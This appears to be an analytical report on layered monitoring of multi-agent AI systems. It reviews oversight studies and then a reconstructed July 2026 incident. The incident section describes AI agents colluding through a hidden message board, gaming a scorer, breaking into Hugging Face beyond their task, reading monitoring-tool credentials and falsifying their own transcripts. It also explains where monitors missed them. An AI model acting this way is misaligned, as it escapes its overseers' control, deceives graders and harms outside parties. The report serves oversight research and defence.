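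The company can test whatever remedy it chooses by planting 100 known errors in old invoices and counting how many both monitors miss. If each monitor misses 10% of the errors, independent monitors would both miss about one, while monitors whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 would both miss five or six. With more than two monitors, the company should check each pair and each small group separately, because an overall average can hide a group that fails together. In one of Hossain and colleagues' experiments, the average correlation among ten judges fell from 0.22 to 0.07 even as a cluster of biased judges failed together on more and more cases.

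A test of this size could never confirm a joint miss rate of one in a million, because that would take millions of known failures. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about life-critical software. At the reliability such software needs, no experiment can show that separately written versions fail independently, and they found the other arguments for assuming independence too weak.

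## Tests of layered monitoring against a single monitor

When a company adds a layer of monitoring, it usually also spends more on computing, lets its monitors read more records and gives them more chances to raise an alarm. Any of these changes could raise the catch rate even if the layering itself didn't help. A fair test has to hold these three factors constant, and none of the tests below fully does so.

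### What a fair test needs

The layered monitors and the single monitor should be tested on the same failures. Catch rates from different sets of failures are hard to compare, since even one detector's catch rate can vary as widely between kinds of attack as that of *LumiMAS* did. Some of the failures should also be undetectable from any single agent's record, or a group-level monitor will have nothing extra to find.

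The layered system and the single monitor also need the same amount of computation. If the layers make three model calls per action, the single monitor should be allowed to read each action three times or run on a larger model. Otherwise, the test may show only that more computation helps.

Studies most often neglect the false alarm rate. Suppose a monitor gives each action a normally distributed suspicion score with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless actions and 2 for harmful ones. With a threshold of 2, the monitor catches 50% of the harmful actions and flags 2.3% of the harmless ones. With a threshold of 1, it catches 84% and flags 16%, although it is no better at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones. Letting either of two reviewers raise an alert also increases both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, so the pair will nearly always look better if only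 catch rates are compared.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a simple monitor that withheld an agent's answer when the record of the run looked unreliable. With GPT-4o mini, the monitor withheld 33.5% of the answers, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. But withholding the same proportion of answers at random would have lowered that share to about 37.1%, so the monitor's choice of which answers to withhold accounts for only about four percentage points of the 23-point drop.

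The monitor did worse in a second comparison. It withheld answers on 186 tasks, and an agent working without the monitor got 100 of those tasks wrong. A random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 that the agent got wrong. The agent's answers vary between runs, which explains part of the gap, but the result provides no evidence that the monitor could identify wrong answers.

Finally, the single monitor needs access to every record that the layers use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that a monitor on each agent may not be enough, because an agent that hands out work can split a harmful task into parts that look innocent, so that no helper's record reveals the harm. The record of the agent that handed out the parts contains all of them, and the paper calls it the natural place to watch. In the invoice system, the monitor would need the supervisor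 agent's record and the log of the shared supplier file.

If a layered system beats a monitor that sees only one agent, the advantage may come entirely from the extra records. In that case, the company could get the same benefit by giving one monitor access to all the records.

### Tiered Agentic Oversight

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, tested three tiers of reviewers modelled on a hospital, where a nurse can pass a difficult case to a physician and the physician can pass it to a specialist. Every reviewer is a language model with instructions for a medical role. A case goes through these steps:

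1. One model chooses the roles that the case needs, and another assigns each role to a tier.
2. Each agent in the starting tier gives a risk level (low, medium, high or critical), a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasons, and a yes or no on whether to escalate. The agents in a tier can also discuss the case.
3. The case moves up if at least one agent in the tier votes to escalate it, or if the tier's joint decision is to escalate. The next tier can refuse the case and send it back with comments.
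4. A final agent reads all the opinions and discussions and writes the assessment.

One vote is enough for escalation, so a tier is more likely to escalate a case than any one of its members. If three agents each recognise 70% of dangerous cases, and their mistakes are independent, the tier will escalate about 97% of those cases. If each also votes to escalate 10% of harmless cases, the tier will escalate about 27% of them. The next tier can reduce these false alarms by refusing escalations, but it may also send back a dangerous case.

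The system can also ask for a human reviewer. Agents often did so even when they were more than 90% confident in their assessment, mostly because they had rated the risk as high or critical.

Kim and colleagues compared the tiers with ten other methods on five healthcare benchmarks. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Benchmark | Task | One model, plain prompt | One model playing every role | Debate between models | Best of the ten alternatives | Three tiers |
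|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | Respond to 450 unethical or unsafe medical requests | 4.42 | 4.49 | 4.81 | 4.81 | 4.85 |
| Red teaming | Respond appropriately to medical prompts designed to provoke mistakes | 48.5 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
| SafetyBench | Answer multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 90.8 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Medical triage | Choose the action that fits a given ethical attribute when resources are scarce | 53.2 | 55.1 | 55.5 | 57.1 | 62.0 |
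| MM-SafetyBench | Resist harmful requests that combine text and images | 84.7 | 89.2 | 87.4 | 89.2 | 90.3 |

The tiered system's lead is most convincing on triage, where it is nearly five points with a reported spread of about two. On red teaming, it leads debate by four points, but the spread is 3.8 for the tiered system and 2.6 for debate. Its lead on SafetyBench is smaller than the spread.

The MedSafetyBench result is not usable evidence for or against layered monitoring. The paper describes the score as a measure of harmfulness, where lower is safer, but its results table marks the highest score as the best. If the description is right, the three tiers ranked last of the eleven methods.

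All the methods faced the same questions, so their failures can be compared, but their budgets differed because the alternatives ranged from a single answer to a debate between several models. In a chart of accuracy and cost on the triage questions, the tiered system generally does better than one model playing every role, but the chart does not compare them at equal cost. The tiered system's final agent also received worked examples. These probably explain only a small part of its lead, since examples raised a single model's triage score from 53.2 to 55.2.

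Kim and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate. On MM-SafetyBench, the score depends only on how often a system gives an unsafe response, so a system that refused every request would get full marks.

The model playing every role is the closest match to a single monitor with all the records, since it reads the same question as the tiers. The tiers scored 6.7 points higher on red teaming and 6.9 points higher on triage. This is some of the best evidence that separate reviewers can do better than one, although the extra computation may account for part of the difference.

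The test still involves reviewing questions and answers rather than monitoring agents as they work. The question contains nearly everything a reviewer needs, whereas the invoice company's reviewers need to check a payment history or make a telephone call. The models, which also included Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3, date from early 2025, and newer ones might benefit more or less from the tiers.

In a separate study, advice from clinicians raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. This suggests a person can contribute knowledge the tiers lack, a different benefit from adding another model.

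### Removing tiers and adding faulty agents

Kim and colleagues removed the agents one tier at a time to find out which tier mattered most. Removing the first tier lowered the safety score most, and removing the third lowered it least. They attribute this to the first tier's role as a filter that handles a large share of the cases.

However, the first tier had three agents and the third had only one, so the test also compared losing three reviewers with losing one. The test used MedSafetyBench too, so its conclusion depends on higher scores indicating greater safety. The finding is still plausible, because a later tier can review only what an earlier one sends up.

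Another test compared the mixed arrangement with versions in which every agent had a role from the same tier. The mixed arrangement scored over 3.2% better, and the version with only specialists did worst. But the mixed arrangement did only slightly better than one model playing every role, so most of the benefit on this test came from considering a case from several perspectives, whether with one model or several agents.

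The order of the models also mattered. Putting the strongest model in the first tier and weaker ones above it worked almost as well as using the strongest model in every tier, while the opposite order did worse. A weak reviewer that confidently rates a dangerous case as low risk keeps it from the stronger reviewers. This result seems to contradict the common practice of first running a check that uses little compute, then running a more compute-intensive one only on what the first check flags. The two are compatible if the first check flags too much rather than too little, as the fast filter in Claude Code's auto mode does.

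Kim and colleagues also replaced some of the agents with faulty ones instructed to rate risks as low, justify doing too little and resist escalation. The score fell as the share of faulty agents rose, but stayed above those of two other multi-agent systems, MedAgents and MDAgents. The one-vote rule may have helped. In the example with three agents that each recognise 70% of dangerous cases, one faulty agent lowers the tier's escalation rate from 97% to 91%, and two lower it to 70%.

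The same rule would be a weakness if a faulty agent voted to escalate everything, because that agent could flood the upper tiers by itself. The experiment tested only agents that understated risks, and neither of the two systems used for comparison was a single monitor.

### A screening layer for messages

Xie and colleagues built and tested the message-screening layer that lowers transmission in their epidemic model. The layer uses a language model to split each message into single claims and a smaller model to compare each claim with those already confirmed. It also records where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it.

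A confirmed claim passes. If a message contains a contradicted claim, the layer blocks the message and returns the claim to the sender with the evidence against it and a request to rewrite. The treatment of unknown claims depends on which of three policies the operator chooses:

- "Speed" forwards unknown claims with a warning and does not add them to the confirmed record.
- "Balanced" verifies unknown claims from influential agents, such as those that summarise or make decisions, and forwards the rest with a warning.
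- "Strict" verifies every unknown claim.

The verification uses the language model GPT-4o mini and a knowledge base that the researchers built. A cap on retries keeps two agents from exchanging a rejected message forever. Once the sender reaches the cap, the layer removes claims that are still contradicted and forwards unknown ones with a stronger warning.

In the invoice system, the finance company's number would contradict the supplier's confirmed account number, so the layer could block it at 9:00. The layer would also block a new number if the supplier had really changed banks. The reading agent could not resolve that conflict by rewriting its message, so the layer would discard the correct number once the rewrites reached the cap.

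Xie and colleagues tested the layer on a chain, a mesh and a star, each built with a different framework. The 60 tasks covered data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge, and each run contained one planted false claim. The claim appeared as a plain statement, as company policy or as an urgent security fix. Three other defences faced the same claims:

- In self-review, each agent checked its own output before sending it.
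- A per-message guardrail called AGrail checked every message and replaced unsafe ones with a placeholder.
- A control-flow guard checked whether each handover between agents followed permitted routes.

| Defence | Final result free of the planted error | Final result usable and free of the error | Average tokens in successful runs | Average seconds in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
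| Per-message guardrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Screening layer, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Screening layer, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Screening layer, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

(Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and "successful" runs are those with a usable result free of the error.)

The guardrail and the control-flow guard often kept the error out by leaving no usable result. A company using such a defence would rarely pay the wrong account, but its legitimate payments would rarely go through either.

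The paper reports that the layer prevents infection in "at least 89%" of runs, which is the average for Speed, the weakest of the three policies. In the star, however, Speed kept out only 58.3% of the false claims presented as company policy. When the false claim was presented as an urgent security fix, all three policies kept it out of 76.7% of runs in the star, so the extra verification in Strict made no difference there.

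The average also includes the plainly worded claims, which seldom affected the result even without a defence. Leaving them out lowers Speed's average to about 86%. More verification did not always help. Strict kept the error out of 98.9% of runs on the data analysis tasks, compared with 83.1% for Speed, but Speed did slightly better on general knowledge, with 92.8% against 89.4%.

The token figures count only successful runs, so they understate how many tokens the weaker defences need for each usable result. If failed runs use about as many tokens as successful ones, the company would use roughly 24,000 tokens per usable result with Speed, 40,000 with self-review, 62,000 with Strict and 181,000 with the guardrail. By this measure, Speed uses the fewest tokens of the four, although a single Speed run uses more than a self-review run.

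Xie and colleagues also switched off parts of the layer under the Strict policy. When the layer could check claims but could not block messages or send them back, only 3.1% of runs ended without the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence. Checking without blocking therefore had almost no benefit, and it used nearly five times as many tokens as no defence.

The comparison tested every method on the same failures but did not give them all the same budget. Because every run contained a planted error, the comparison did not measure how often the layer would block correct claims in ordinary runs. The share of usable results is some evidence that the layer did not block too much, since excessive blocking would have ruined more of the work. The researchers' knowledge base may have given Balanced and Strict an advantage over the other defences, but Speed, which skips verification against it, still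 did well.

The layer is a single group-level monitor with a memory of the whole conversation. No other monitor reviews its decisions, and it does not escalate to a person. The results favour one monitor with a shared memory over checks that look at one agent, message or handover at a time. They do not show whether adding another layer above it would help.

### Hierarchical and flat teams

Most studies of hierarchical teams test how agents divide the work, so they don't show whether layered monitoring works better than a single monitor. A supervisor agent may improve the result by detecting errors, which is monitoring, but it may also do so by assigning tasks well or because it has several answers to choose from.

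*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses a formal model in which several agents work on separate tasks and the whole job fails if any error reaches the end. Suppose four agents each make an error 10% of the time. Without a check, the job fails in 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of cases. If a hub detects and removes a share d of the errors, the failure rate becomes 1 − (1 − 0.1 × (1 − d))⁴, which is 18.5% when d is 50% and 3.9% when d is 90%. A hub that detects no errors leaves the rate at 34%. The model leaves out errors that the hub itself makes. When Xie and colleagues planted errors in a supervisor, those errors reached every agent.

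Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, planted a faulty agent in six multi-agent systems. They tested the systems on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation, and introduced errors by changing the agent's instructions or altering its messages.

| Structure | Systems tested | Faulty agent | Average fall in performance |
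|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Two chains of three and five agents | The agent that wrote the code | 23.7% |
| Flat | Two systems in which all agents talked to each other | The assistant or programmer | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | A debate with a judge, and a team with a critic | A debater or the agent that solved the task | 5.5% |

The paper's conclusion gives larger falls for the hierarchical systems (12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of planting errors), so the exact size of their advantage is uncertain. Each structure also had only two systems, and they differed in other ways.

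Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to a higher-level agent that receives several versions of the answer. The judge in the debate could compare the faulty debater's answer with another one, while no agent in a chain with one coder had a second program to compare. The result may therefore be due more to having a second answer than to hierarchy. In the main tests, the faulty agent was never the judge or the critic. In two of the other systems, programming scores fell further when the researchers corrupted the agents that assigned work than when they corrupted the agents that carried it out.

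Their repairs provide better evidence about monitoring. They tested an "Inspector", which read every message between agents and corrected errors, and a "Challenger" instruction for agents to question each other's work. In a chain of three agents, the programming score fell from 76.2 to 43.3 when one agent had faulty instructions. Without changing the chain into a hierarchy, the Inspector raised the score to 74.4, the Challenger instruction raised it to 70.7, and both together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

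Huang and colleagues also ran both repairs on a chain with no planted errors. The score was 76.4 with the Inspector and 74.6 with the Challenger instruction, close to the original 76.2. This suggests that the monitor does not damage good work, but it does not give a false alarm rate. They did not match the budgets, and an Inspector that reads every message adds many model calls.

Planting an obvious error sometimes improved the final result, because the other agents asked for a correction and the faulty agent then also fixed an older mistake. In another case, agents accepted code that was still wrong because a comment claimed the bug had been corrected. A monitor that reads an agent's account of its work could make the same mistake, which supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from its reviewer.

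These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and their results may not apply to current models. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of large models reached near-total consensus and corrected few errors, while smaller models stayed more independent. If that is generally true, a judge given two answers from current models may more often get the same wrong answer twice.

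### Teams with an equal budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, came closer to an equal budget by letting a single agent take as many steps in total as a whole team. Yubin Kim is also the first author of *Tiered Agentic Oversight*. The study covered 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how each structure changed the success rate relative to a single agent on five of the six benchmarks.

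| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Independent agents | Agents that discuss the task | Agents under a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

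The supervisor did better than discussion on two of these five tasks and worse on three. On the remaining benchmark, command-line work, a supervisor lowered the success rate by 19.2%. Across all the benchmarks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%. Teams did well when agents could work on separate parts of a task, as in financial analysis, and badly when each step depended on the one before.

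The budgets may still have differed, since Kim and colleagues report that teams with a supervisor had an overhead of 285%, or nearly four times a single agent's token use. Even with the extra tokens, a supervisor often failed to improve the result.

The study reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under a supervisor. These factors estimate, from records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often the agents failed than a single agent. Comparing failure rates gives factors of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

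*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the larger factors alongside its model of failure rates, but they can't measure the same quantity as the model. In the model, n agents together can fail at most n times as often as one agent, and the teams here had no more than four agents. The larger factors did not significantly predict whether a team succeeded once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other measures of coordination.

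In one study, teams of agents tended to lose their advantage over a single agent once the single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. Newer models pass that level on more tasks, so companies may have less to gain from adding agents to do the work. They need monitors just as much, because a more capable agent working alone can still pay the wrong account.

### Comparing monitors directly

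A direct comparison would keep the agents and their work the same and change only the monitoring. Boston and colleagues did this but could not show which monitors were best, because the monitors' findings did not distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones. *AgentSoV* (2026) states that no dedicated benchmark yet tests where to place monitors in a multi-agent system on a limited budget. It also cites tests in which how a monitor collected its observations could matter more than the strength of its model, so comparing layers with a poorly designed single monitor would make the layers look better than they are.

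Two papers from 2026 cover parts of the comparison between layered and single monitors. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* includes a hierarchical monitor whose lowest layer reads sections of an agent's record and whose upper layers read only summaries. A detail such as an account number could be lost in the first summary. *Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks* compares monitoring each agent separately with monitoring them jointly. It treats joint monitoring as a best case because the monitor must already know which agents are working together. Layers might help with that problem if alerts from local monitors showed which records to read together.

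The invoice company could run a fair test on its old invoices with planted errors. It would compare three arrangements on the same budget: local monitors alone, one monitor with all the records, and the full set of layers. Before the test, it would adjust each arrangement to flag 1% of correct invoices. With 2,000 correct invoices, each arrangement would raise about 20 false alarms, and the count would typically vary by four or five by chance.

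The company should count the errors each arrangement catches before 16:00 and report separate totals for errors visible in one record and errors that appear only when a monitor compares several. In a combined total, a large number of easy single-record errors could hide a failure to catch the others.

A test comparing the two would also need more planted errors than its designers might expect. Suppose one monitor catches 90 of 100 planted errors, and the layers catch those 90 and five more. If the two were equally good, all five differences would favour the same side by chance about 6% of the time. With 200 errors, ten differences in the same direction would be convincing. But if the layers caught 16 errors that the single monitor missed, and missed six that it caught, the result would again be doubtful, even though the layers had caught ten more in total.

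## What monitoring missed in the July 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the intrusion.

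The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a program. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them and meant each to work alone. But they all downloaded software from one internal server, and some began leaving notes for each other there. The server connected them, just as the supplier file connects the three invoice teams.

Many of the agents on this improvised message board had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

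OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitors that read its models' chain of thought did not run on these evaluations. The incident therefore did not test a full set of monitoring layers, only security software and the people who received its alerts.

### Warnings before the intrusion

The dates and times in this table are in UTC and come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

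| Date | Sign | Who noticed | Response | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on the server asking others for a missing file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | None | 60 days before the intrusion |
| About 26 May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet without permission | An internal team | None reported | About six weeks before the intrusion |
| 27 June | Agents scan the research network | A security tool, then responders, who trace the scan to ExploitGym and find the message board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Two weeks before the intrusion |
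| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes the server unavailable | A monitoring alert, then responders, who find that agents have administrator access | OpenAI takes the server offline, rebuilds it and restarts cyber evaluations on 7 July | Server offline within about a day |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start new message boards | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | None | 11 days before the next reported alert |
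| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access | About two days after the first theft of its credentials |
| 19 July | Accounts linked to the server behave unusually | A security tool, at 12:03 | OpenAI begins stopping the runs at 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turn up among the agents' files | OpenAI's responders | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation | A week after the intrusion ended |

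Coordination began weeks before the intrusion. The first known note dates from 12 May, and the first confirmed two-way exchange on a second copy of the server dates from 17 June. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the events in May, but several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had been creating message boards since at least that month. They also read a transcript from 26 June in which an agent discovers one.

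OpenAI also accepts in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and its shorter account says they "should have".

The alert on 27 June was the best opportunity to intervene. Responders found both the evaluation and the message board, but the run continued. According to OpenAI, on 5 July the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or understand its significance, though one team had noticed it as early as May. An alert that gave those leaders the May and June observations might have led to a different decision on 7 July.

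The response on 5 and 6 July removed the agents' administrator access but did not contain the behaviour. Rebuilding the server erased the old messages as a side effect. Erasing stored text might have helped in the AI Village, where the false contact list had survived in files and memories. In the OpenAI incident, the tendency to look for other agents came at least partly from training, and OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board existed. The agents had a new board the day after the evaluations restarted.

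OpenAI's monitoring does not seem to have ended the intrusion either. Many of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

During the delay on 19 July between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs, agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

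### What each layer could have shown

A local monitor reading a single agent's transcript would often have found enough to raise an alert. Agents wrote openly about finding the message board, and many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." However, the monitor would have had to read millions of tokens in many cases, and it could not have determined whether the group had ten members or a thousand.

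The agents did not monitor each other. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so. Some thought it was not their task or found no easy way to do it, and some raised concerns on the message board instead. A few agents refused to take part in the attack, but nobody read their refusals, so these did not warn anyone.

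Traffic on the shared server would have revealed the scale of the agents' activity. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face about two days later. The server was meant to deliver software packages, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that under 5% of the other entries in the same storage area came from ordinary use. A monitor that only counted new entries would probably have detected the change, though someone would still have had to find out what the entries meant.

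Comparing runs could have helped explain the behaviour. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A group-level monitor that sorted suspicious runs by task could have pointed to the unsolved tasks, and staff could have removed any that were impossible. The comparison would have been even simpler on 11 July, because hundreds of agents with different tasks turned to the same outside company within hours.

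Such a monitor can also miss a rise in serious unauthorised communication if it tracks only the total. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant while the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

The final evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the attack came from comparing OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account.

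### Would OpenAI's present monitors have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Wijk and colleagues did not assess this claim.

The claim is plausible because the agents showed little interest in hiding their reasoning, even though they tried to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. A monitor of this kind would be less useful against agents that did hide their reasoning.

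For its reviews after the incident, OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the same events it had learned from. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, so the result is hard to judge.

Even if the claim is right, "more than a day" may not be much of an improvement. Responders had the 27 June alert two weeks before the breach and had already connected it to the message board, so they needed a reason to stop the run more than they needed another alert.

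OpenAI also says, based on preliminary tests, that auto-review, its automatic reviewer for Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each incident transcript it tested. But auto-review checks only actions that need extra permission, and the agents wrote their first notes with access that OpenAI had already given them. So auto-review might have caught the attack but missed the group starting to form.

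### Records that the agents had falsified

Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. These transcripts showed false results, and sometimes commands that had never run. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise.

The agents altered their transcripts to deceive the scorer. They believed it would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, but OpenAI's version did not do this. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent said it was altering its transcript to deceive a person.

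The 7% applies only to agents that used the message board. It is probably an underestimate even for them, because the search missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the main board, and more skilful falsifications would be harder to detect. An earlier search for deception had not found any falsified tool calls.

OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors read. However, Wijk and colleagues found the false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's monitors read a different record or OpenAI did not count these cases. Neither account resolves this, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publishing theirs.

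A monitor can judge only what its record contains. Suppose the invoice company's reading agent could edit its own log to show the supplier's old account number while writing the finance company's number to the shared file. The local monitor would compare the log with the supplier's payment history and find no problem. A second monitor reading the same log would also miss the switch.

The company should therefore use software outside the agent's control to write the log, and should not let the agent change the log. It should also keep a second record at the receiving end, such as the supplier file's own history or the bank's list of payments. A mismatch between the two records is a reason for an alert, even when each looks normal.

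Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the server and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more, but could not trace the last one. Missing stretches of transcript explained most of the cases without an exact match. A company could run the same check while its agents work and investigate any message that no transcript accounts for.

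In this incident, though, the agents could have altered the second record. They had administrator access to the server by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

### Limits of the outside investigation

The investigation covered how the agents behaved. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI monitored the agents, how well its safeguards worked, how it handled the incident or what it planned to change. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

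As a result, the most important facts about monitoring come from OpenAI alone, including what the internal team saw in May, why staff let the run continue on 27 June and what the leaders knew on 5 July. In a July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was working with the security company CrowdStrike to validate its understanding of the agents' actions. CrowdStrike advised OpenAI, and neither of the August reports contains a separate assessment by CrowdStrike.

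OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that some of their drafting and editing decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their findings.

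The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents on the message board had approved it.

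Wijk and colleagues did not catch an analysis agent lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if one had lied. The same risk applies to any layer of monitors built on the model it watches.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the more capable Astra class, the requirement also covers all other tool use.

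The more important change may be what happens after an alert. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, a run continued unless someone found a reason to stop it.

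If OpenAI meets both targets, a severe alert should lead to a pause within about an hour, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July. A pause that fast would have made a difference on 11 July, when agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers about eleven and a half hours after the first theft of the company's credentials.

OpenAI is also working on software that would stop an evaluation if nobody answers a page, and on a way to halt all runs of one type at once. New escalation rules will make unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate, and will specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules address the problem from May and June, when people noticed the message board but no decision followed.

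The company also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward stage of training, for its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security. When it published its two accounts on 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and some other research was slowly resuming under the new controls.

Several of the new tools were still in development, so the August accounts could not show whether they worked. Under the pause rule, each false alarm can also interrupt research. If there are many, responders may start to dismiss alerts quickly to keep their experiments running, much as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands after a long series of harmless ones.

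OpenAI plans to add decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them, and automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. The probes could provide the missing evidence if OpenAI published how many staged violations its monitors caught and how many of those led to a pause within an hour.
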